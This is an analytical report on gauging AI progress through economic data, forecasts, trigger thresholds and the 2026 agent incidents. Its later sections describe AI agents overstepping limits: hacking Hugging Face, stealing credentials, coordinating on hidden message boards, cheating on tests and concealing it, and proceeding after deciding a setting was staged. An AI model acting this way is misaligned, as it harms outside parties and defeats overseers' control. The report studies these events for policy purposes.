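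Employment in exposed jobs changed by only a few percentage points over roughly the same period. One reason the change was small is that, at a success rate of 41.3%, more than half of the AI's work is unacceptable to the client. Somebody therefore has to check every project, which can take much of the time the AI saved. Savings could rise suddenly once failures become rare enough for clients to stop checking everything, even if the success rate rises smoothly.

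The index also depends on which model people use. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% by Anthropic's figures, half the score of Fable 5.2. An employer who tried AI early in the autumn and rejected it could have relied on a result that was out of date by November.

### Revenue and construction

Developers' revenue shows what customers think AI is worth. According to Fortune, Anthropic's securities filing showed revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion and about 12 times as much as a year earlier. When Christiano made the revenue argument, he guessed that all such AI systems together would earn about $1 billion in 2023.

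Anthropic's revenue would have to double a little over seven times to reach $10 trillion a year. That would take just over three years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, or about 17 months at the previous quarter's 144%. Neither rate is a forecast, and they differ so much that a few quarters of revenue are little help in predicting the date. Industry totals are more informative than one company's revenue, which can also rise because the company has won customers from a rival or raised prices.

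Developers' spending shows what they expect. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company must be counting on much more growth. These commitments are stronger evidence of what its executives believe than a speech would be, though the executives could be wrong.

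Official statistics also reflect these expectations. The US Census Bureau publishes monthly figures on data-centre construction, which Soto and colleagues treat as a leading indicator because companies put up the buildings before they fill them with computers. Buildings are only part of the cost, so analysts also need the quarterly data on computer equipment, though those include ordinary office machines. Carollo and colleagues found that data-centre investment had climbed sharply, and that AI-related price rises, including those for memory chips, were large enough to push up overall inflation.

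Building data centres adds to economic output even if the AI inside them never does anything useful, so a construction boom can look like the start of the growth Christiano described. Furman told Feng that AI was still affecting the US economy mainly through demand from this kind of spending.

### Interest rates and share prices

Financial markets react to news within minutes, and investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that markets should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world.

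People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. In a standard economic model,

r = δ + x + γg

where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. Chow and colleagues found that countries where people expect faster growth do tend to have higher long-term real rates. Rates at the time were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

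The argument works well against the claim that investors are confident of a transformation, but much less well against the claim that they see a serious risk of one. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that the repayment is nearly worthless to them. In the same model, this raises the bond's annual yield by about −ln(1 − p)/30. The increase is 2.3 percentage points if p is 50%, but only 0.35 points if p is 10%, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide an increase that small.

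Other effects could offset even this. Workers who fear losing their wages to AI have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Investors who expect extinction can profit from a bet on higher rates only if others come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. But borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. Taken at face value, the releases made investors less inclined to expect transformative AI, even though METR was measuring very fast growth in capability during this period.

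Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a better indicator than world output, though not a great one. Share prices depend on future profits, which competition can reduce however capable the models become. On 23 July 2026 the seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion in value. Feng linked the sell-off to doubts about spending, after Alphabet and Tesla reported strong revenue growth but negative free cash flow. Investors also can't price in an internal model they haven't heard of.

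### Which signs come first

| Indicator | When figures appear | Latest reading | Likely timing relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing commitments and data-centre construction | Quarterly filings; monthly construction data | $895 billion committed by Anthropic | Ahead, but reflects expectations |
| Remote Labor Index | When someone tests a new model | 41.3% | About the same time, for public models |
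| Developers' revenue | About a month after the quarter | $17 billion for Anthropic | Months behind |
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs | Monthly | 19% shortfall | A year or more behind |
| National productivity | Five weeks after the quarter, then revised | 2.4% growth over the year | Probably years behind |
| Long-term interest rates | Continuously | Typically fell around releases in 2023 and 2024 | Possibly ahead, but very hard to interpret |

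The signs conflict mostly because businesses take time to put a new ability to use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Executives surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) described adoption as widespread but shallow, and perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure.

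Productivity can fall when firms first adopt AI. Furman divides firms into three groups. Most have not used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it, which adds hours of work without adding output. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and become much more productive. As more firms move into the last group, national productivity could rise quickly without any new advance in AI.

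The delay makes productivity a poor early warning, but it is no reason to dismiss AI's economic effects. If productivity figures lagged capability by three years, AI's time horizon would double about ten times in that period at METR's November pace. Governments would get much earlier warning from revenue and the Remote Labor Index.

None of the figures on sales or jobs would reflect a model that a developer kept for its own research. Christiano suggested that costs might be a more robust measure than revenue, because a company has to pay for the computing power its AI uses even when it has no customers. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. But an outsider can't tell from the total how much of that computing served customers and how much went into building the next model. Chan and colleagues' proposed measure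 of how companies divide their computing power would show this, but only if the companies reported it.

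## Forecasts and warning signs chosen in advance

Economic figures show what AI has already done, usually some months late. Governments can also try to look ahead by asking forecasters when AI will reach a certain level, or by deciding now which developments would worry them and watching for those. They can do the second even if nobody can predict a date.

### Asking people for dates

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main forecasting methods for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

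In the largest surveys, AI researchers estimate when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which roughly means machines that outperform people at every task. The median estimate moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when the RAND review appeared, and an official who cited that survey in 2026 was citing opinions from before the first reasoning models.

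The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that beat people at every task. Employers need time to adopt a technology, but 69 years seems too long. An analysis of older predictions, based on limited data, found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. The 2023 median for machines that beat people at every task was also in that range, at 24 years ahead.

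Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone and score them once the answer is known. Their forecasts change within days of an important event, and Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus has a good record on well-specified, short-term questions. In 2020, its median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. But a platform needs questions that somebody can settle, so its definition of artificial general intelligence is narrower and easier to satisfy than what most people mean. On markets that use money, few people want to tie up their funds for decades, and a rich participant could move the price of a thinly traded question.

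Forecasting tournaments have participants debate their predictions as well as scoring them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months debating the risks of AI and trying to persuade each other, but they still disagreed substantially at the end. Skill at predicting elections or prices over the next year may not carry over to events that have never happened.

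### Extending a model or a trend

Other forecasters start from measurements. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated how much computing the human brain does, then projected when developers could afford to train an AI on a comparable scale. It gave a median date of about 2050. Similar models using newer data on computing and training efficiency give dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing vary by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in that number can move the forecast by decades. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computing is enough to match its abilities.

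A simpler method is to extend a measured trend, such as the growth of time horizons. This can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, but it has done fairly well so far. According to Sarma and colleagues, the longer-run trend implied that AI would carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, while the faster recent trend implied late 2026 or early 2027. The best public models were finishing week-long tasks by November 2026, in line with the faster trend.

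### Forecasts that can now be checked

Most forecasts about advanced AI concern dates that haven't arrived, so the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge anyone's reliability, according to the RAND review. Epoch AI similarly complained that many AI papers describe progress as fast, but few people say exactly how fast or whether anyone predicted it. Still, a few numerical forecasts have been tested against actual results.

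In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. According to Live Science, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

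The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the 81% forecast scores 0.04 while the 30% forecast scores 0.49. One question proves little, since events with a 30% chance do happen. The date is more informative, because spreading the 30% evenly over 15 years gives 2026 a chance of only about 2%, and spreading the 81% the same way gives it about 5%.

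The institute's survey of April and May 2026 also became outdated quickly. While it was still running, METR published a result for Mythos Preview that already accounted for most of the rise in time horizons that the experts expected by the end of the year.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the most instructive, because Cotra works at METR and explained the reasoning. On 14 January the best public model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours instead, in case the recent trend was faster, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

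Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. METR's set then had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That month, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

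Cotra's January forecast now looks more accurate than the correction. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of the original range and well short of 100. The comparison is imperfect, because METR changed its tasks in November and tested only public models, while Cotra was guessing at AI's true ability and doubted that METR could measure it. But Cotra, a specialist who revised the forecast within weeks and on good evidence, may still have revised it too far.

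Cotra also explained why AI might quickly become able to do long tasks. A one-hour task is hard to split up because each step depends on the last. A month-long project can usually be divided among several people, and a year-long one nearly always has to be. If large projects are mostly bundles of smaller ones, then AI that reliably manages 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some AI agents assigning work to others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Still, her argument implies that a steady trend in the length of tasks AI can complete could lead to a sudden change in what AI can do.

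Some forecasters instead overestimated the speed of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The scenario described AI taking over coding and then developing into superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

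This error delays the scenario less than its size might suggest. Takeoff in *AI 2027* begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the predicted speed, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. A government that dismissed the scenario because it was a third too fast would have gained less than a year before takeoff began.

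### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates repeatedly during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

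Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. It found that the pace had doubled. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the earlier one, so the speed-up from AI was about 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also put it at 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that had predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

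The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had put even odds on this happening by the end of 2028, so the expected date moved at least a year closer in under three months. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

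They used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgment about what to try next) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each point of measured capability brings | July or December 2027 |
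| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these dates are too early. The February date is also weak because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, so the model may be wrong in ways that discarding the other runs can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

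Other people changed their views at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff, said in November that AIs could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many of these changes should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along.

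*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) illustrates how fast informed opinion can change. Earlier in the year, Wiblin had set out to explain why people kept pushing back their forecasts for advanced AI. He called the result perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

These swings make a forecast date a poor basis for a law that takes a year or more to pass. Someone who acted on the August date would have counted on at least a year more than the same forecasters expected in November, and the forecasters could move the date back again. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend treating forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare because a war is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting to agree on its probability. Mowshowitz similarly argues that, to be adequate, a plan must work whether or not superintelligence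 arrives in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues add that a probability alone does little to help someone choose a policy. An official told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular law would change that chance. Forecasters could help more by estimating when the event would happen with and without the law.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. Experts list the advances that they think must come before some outcome, such as AI that is as generally capable as people. They then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from each advance to whatever depends on it. An advance that several others depend on becomes a "canary", named after the birds that coal miners once took underground because bad air affected the birds first.

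Suppose, for example, that experts map the abilities AI would need to replace a human researcher. They think it must be able to run a project for weeks and choose good research questions, and that both abilities require it to learn from its own past work. Learning from past work is then the canary, because the other two abilities depend on it. If AI acquires that ability, officials should expect further advances in quick succession. A high score on a trivia quiz would be much weaker evidence of coming advances, because nothing else on the map depends on it.

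The method has an advantage over asking for dates, because experts can agree on what depends on what even if one expects the outcome in 2030 and another in 2060. It also gives them something definite to argue about. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the method to support democratic governance as well as early planning, and people outside the field can question a map of this kind.

Warning signs chosen in advance fail if AI reaches the outcome by a route nobody predicted. For instance, it might keep good written notes instead of learning the way people do. The expected warning sign would then not appear, even as the danger grew. Officials would also have to look for these signs inside AI companies, where they would appear first.

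### Two triggers from RAND

A warning sign becomes a trigger when people have agreed in advance what to do if it appears. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

AI has arguably reached the software trigger. By February it had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which would take a person many weeks or months, though Cotra noted that the results weren't perfect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, so its horizon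 on the easily checked tasks would be about 240 hours, or six working weeks. The author had expected a factor of only about four, so this specialist's forecast was also too low.

But an ordinary software project has vague goals and customers who change their minds. By November, the best public models could complete METR's own tasks that take people about a week, but only with a 50% success rate. Whether AI has met RAND's condition depends on whether "projects" includes the messy ones and what success rate is required, and the RAND example doesn't specify either.

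The research trigger is harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If leading work is the same as substantially automating it, Anthropic was about halfway to the 50% threshold. If work counts as substantially automated when AI does most of it under human direction, the share could already be above 50%, since AI writes most of the code. The 26% figure also covers only one company, and RAND's example doesn't specify whose research counts.

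Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI able to build its own successor without people is "not there yet". A warning triggered only once AI can do this would leave very little time to respond. A 50% threshold would be better, provided that someone defines what the percentage measures.

### How often the alarm is false

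Even a good warning sign will often appear when there is no danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of cases (new models, for example) are dangerous, and that a sign appears in 90% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
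| All cases | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The sign appears 270 times, and 90 of those cases are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(danger given the sign) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 1/3

When the sign appears, the chance of danger is only a third, much lower than most people would expect from a sign that catches 90% of dangers. Harmless cases are nine times as common as dangerous ones, so even a modest error rate among them produces more alarms than the real dangers do. The absence of the sign is more informative, since it lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 1.4%.

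Is one in three enough to act on? That depends on the cost of acting compared with the harm it would prevent. If the action would fully prevent the harm, it is worth taking whenever

chance of danger > cost of acting / harm prevented

An extra month of testing that costs a hundredth as much as the possible harm is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%. A long halt to AI development that costs half as much as the harm needs a chance above 50%, so a warning sign that indicates a one-in-three chance wouldn't justify it alone. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is about how the cost of a pause compares with the harm. People who think the harm could be extinction will want to stop at far less than a one-in-three chance, unlike people who have in mind a bad year of cyberattacks.

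With these numbers, two in three alarms are false, and if the cases are independent, there is a 30% chance that the first three are all false. Officials who halted development each time would look foolish even though the sign had worked as designed, and they might have no political support left by the fourth alarm.

One way to reduce this problem is to require one sign before taking small actions and two before taking large ones. If the second sign has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the chance of danger when both appear is 69%. But the errors of two coding benchmarks are not independent, because whatever makes one misleading probably affects the other. Waiting for a second sign also leaves less time to act.

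Officials could instead choose a stricter sign, such as one that appears in 60% of dangerous cases and 2% of harmless ones. When that sign appeared, the case would be dangerous 77% of the time. But it would miss 40 of the 100 dangerous cases, and it would probably appear later, since the clearest evidence tends to come when the danger is close.

This calculation assumes that the error rates are known. Doctors can learn how often a medical test is wrong by checking thousands of patients, but no comparable record exists for dangerous AI systems. If the warning sign appears in 40% of harmless cases rather than the assumed 20%, the chance of danger falls from a third to a fifth. Officials can still use the calculation to identify which number they disagree about.

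### Moving the threshold

Agreeing in advance on which warning sign should trigger action is supposed to stop people from explaining the sign away when it appears. The pressure to explain it away is strongest then, because acting has become harder and the sign no longer seems as strange. For example, a company could decide that AI doesn't really "lead" a project if a person approved the plan. Lorica raised the underlying problem after METR's November assessment, asking what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

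Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress is the clearest case so far. The dispute was over whether the company had crossed the threshold, and the published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote it. METR could find a crossing plausible and still call the risk low without contradicting itself, because an early warning would be useless if it came only when the risk was already high. But a company can easily use the low risk as a reason to treat the crossing as unimportant.

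Some changes to a threshold are justified. The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict when its automated coder would arrive, then adopted other measures in August. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knew what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. A government that had tied a law to a 100-hour time horizon would have faced a different problem. In May, METR's tests stopped giving reliable figures above 16 hours, so the government would have had to choose a new measure just as AI was approaching the limit.

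Developers can also adapt to a threshold. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Sarma and colleagues warn that thresholds based on computing power are crude and give companies a reason to stay just below them. California's threshold of 10^26 operations could create the same incentive.

A trigger is harder to evade if the agreement specifies the test, the required success rate and someone outside the developer who decides whether the AI has passed. The agreement should also specify what happens if the test stops working. If it treats the trigger as met until someone builds a better test, the developer has a reason to help build one. Otherwise, the developer can keep training while everyone else looks for a new test.

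## Whether incidents alarm the public and politicians

People who ignore test scores and forecasts may still react to an accident. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers during cybersecurity tests. The response to those incidents is evidence for or against older predictions about what would alarm people.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for an unmistakable sign of danger from AI. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. When three ordinary students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even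 when the smoke made them cough.

If three students each had an independent 75% chance of reacting, at least one would react in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reacted in only 38% of the groups. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm while glancing at the others, who are also acting calm.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone can hear it and knows that the others can too. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky thought that no event in AI could do the same, because people can always explain an achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, one lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had supposed.

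Experts might not see the danger coming either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then helped achieve it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years, they were silent, and then two of them offered tentative answers.

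MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or, at best, act when it is too late to help much.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment makes groups slow to respond to danger, but doubted that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to overcome this embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once somebody in a vest told them to.

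Grace thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. One person mentions an odd smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer grew this way. A few scientists were worried, others investigated, and after the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them raised concerns, although some colleagues opposed them to the end. Japan had still not surrendered three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, even though the bombing was about as clear a signal as anyone could send.

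These examples are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but weaker evidence that people will act fast enough on AI. A debate about the ozone layer could go on for years without the problem becoming many times larger, while AI's time horizon doubles several times a year.

Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set off the bell, and someone in authority insists that everyone leave. Nobody looks frightened for writing such a rule long before a fire. Yudkowsky may be right that no AI event will be an alarm by itself, but governments could set a trigger by agreeing beforehand to treat a particular event as an alarm.

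### The case for warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. Gradual progress makes warning shots more likely because there should be a period when models can do something alarming but can't yet hide it or cause irreversible damage. If four doublings separate those two levels of ability, the period lasts more than 14 months at METR's November pace, and developers will probably train several generations of models during it. If one sudden advance covers all four doublings, there may be no warning shot.

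Some people think that only a warning shot will make others act. *Warning Shots*, an essay on risk, gives a personal example. The writer knew that eating pizza several times a week was unhealthy, but changed this habit only after seeing blood test results.

However, people can misread a warning shot. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that worrying behaviour first appears in weak systems that seem harmless, so researchers get used to it and are less concerned when stronger systems behave the same way. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. If the argument is right, gradual progress produces more warnings but makes each one less effective.

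People may also blame something other than AI. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* estimates a 60% chance that automated malicious software will do more damage than its makers intended and cause major incidents, without any resulting alarm focusing on AI. It gives only a 10% chance that such software will set off an AI fire alarm, since people would mostly blame the humans who made it. If AI overtakes people in one field after another, the essay predicts "massive confusion about whether to be alarmed".

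### What happened in 2026, and who knew when

METR had warned of this kind of incident. After studying four developers, it reported in May that their internal AI agents might already be able to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing about it, and might have a reason to do so (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Congress was also paying some attention to AI security. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 4 June (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

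Four sets of incidents became public between July and September. In all four, AI agents acted without authorisation on external computer systems or websites, mostly to complete a test or appear to complete it.

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, gives the dates of the escape and the attack, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* covers what OpenAI disclosed about the preceding months. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the attack with incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes agents that used a German wiki as a message board, but less is known about them.

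| Incident | When it began | When the organisation knew | When officials knew | When the public knew | What later inquiries added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents were exchanging messages from May; attack from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI noticed unauthorised access to an internal system on 4 July, and found the escape on 18 or 19 July | FBI: before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, exact date unknown. White House: after OpenAI's disclosure, exact date unknown | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Months of cooperation between agents; stolen credentials on four other platforms; attempts at concealment |
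| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early September | Similar messages on other websites; OpenAI said this was separate from the Hugging Face attack |
| UK AI Security Institute's own tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though the institute is itself part of the government | 4 August | IST judged the most serious case more concerning than the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest case | Late July, when it searched its records | Unknown | Late July | Meta then found similar cases involving its own models |

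OpenAI disclosed its role within about three days of finding the escape. Most of the delay came earlier, because the company didn't know what its agents were doing. The agents had been communicating for about two months before the outage of 4 July revealed that some had gained administrator privileges. OpenAI treated this internal warning as an ordinary security fault. According to the Center for AI Safety, it revoked the privileges, fixed the system and continued training. The agents built another message board within days and attacked Hugging Face a week after the outage.

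IST also reports that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same weakness in the test environment and given up. An observer could have taken this as proof that the environment was safe enough. A somewhat more capable model then got through it, so a gradual improvement in ability led to a sudden change in the outcome.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice an intruder because it is an AI company with its own AI-based defences, which did much of the detecting. IST points out that similar intrusions at less well-defended organisations could easily have done more damage. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the legal reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, so what the public learned depended on voluntary disclosure.

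Anthropic's review shows how easily such behaviour can go unnoticed. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems. An auditor who read a thousand runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the search.

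### The inquiries and METR's testimony

OpenAI let three outside researchers briefly investigate the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days investigating and published a 91-page report on 26 August, according to Platformer. METR stressed that they had reviewed specific questions and had not fully investigated the causes. It has urged independent investigations of the root causes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

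On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), says that rising public concern makes it critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems have done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test, that roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

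Painter added that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this larger effort. This supports part of the case for warning shots, since the agents were capable enough to attempt concealment but not to succeed. Catching them is only limited reassurance, though, because if later agents hide their behaviour well, there will be no incident to investigate.

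### Is "rogue" the right word?

The agents IST studied seemed to be trying to finish a task or appear to finish it. IST found no evidence that they were pursuing purposes of their own, which is what the word "rogue" suggested in headlines and at the Senate hearing. All the incidents happened in similar conditions, with some safety filters off, no live monitoring and a route to the internet. In Anthropic's cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

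On this view, the incidents were mostly failures of ordinary computer security. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) accept that language models carry real risks but say that people can test and largely control them with well-established security practices and policies.

This objection is right about motives but leaves out some of the evidence. Records of the OpenAI agents' reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test and continued anyway. A Claude model reasoned that one action would be a real attack and was "not okay", then decided that the setting was staged and carried on. Better security around the test environment would not correct either line of reasoning. Axios reported that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

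METR's narrower definition avoids most of the dispute. Agents that exchange messages for two months without their developer noticing are operating without human knowledge, whatever their goals. The word "rogue" is misleading when it implies a wish for power or freedom, because people who don't believe in such a wish may dismiss the whole incident.

### How Congress responded

Members of Congress reacted within days. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that a Democrat and a Republican proposed a bill soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In August, many members of Congress wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for more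 information.

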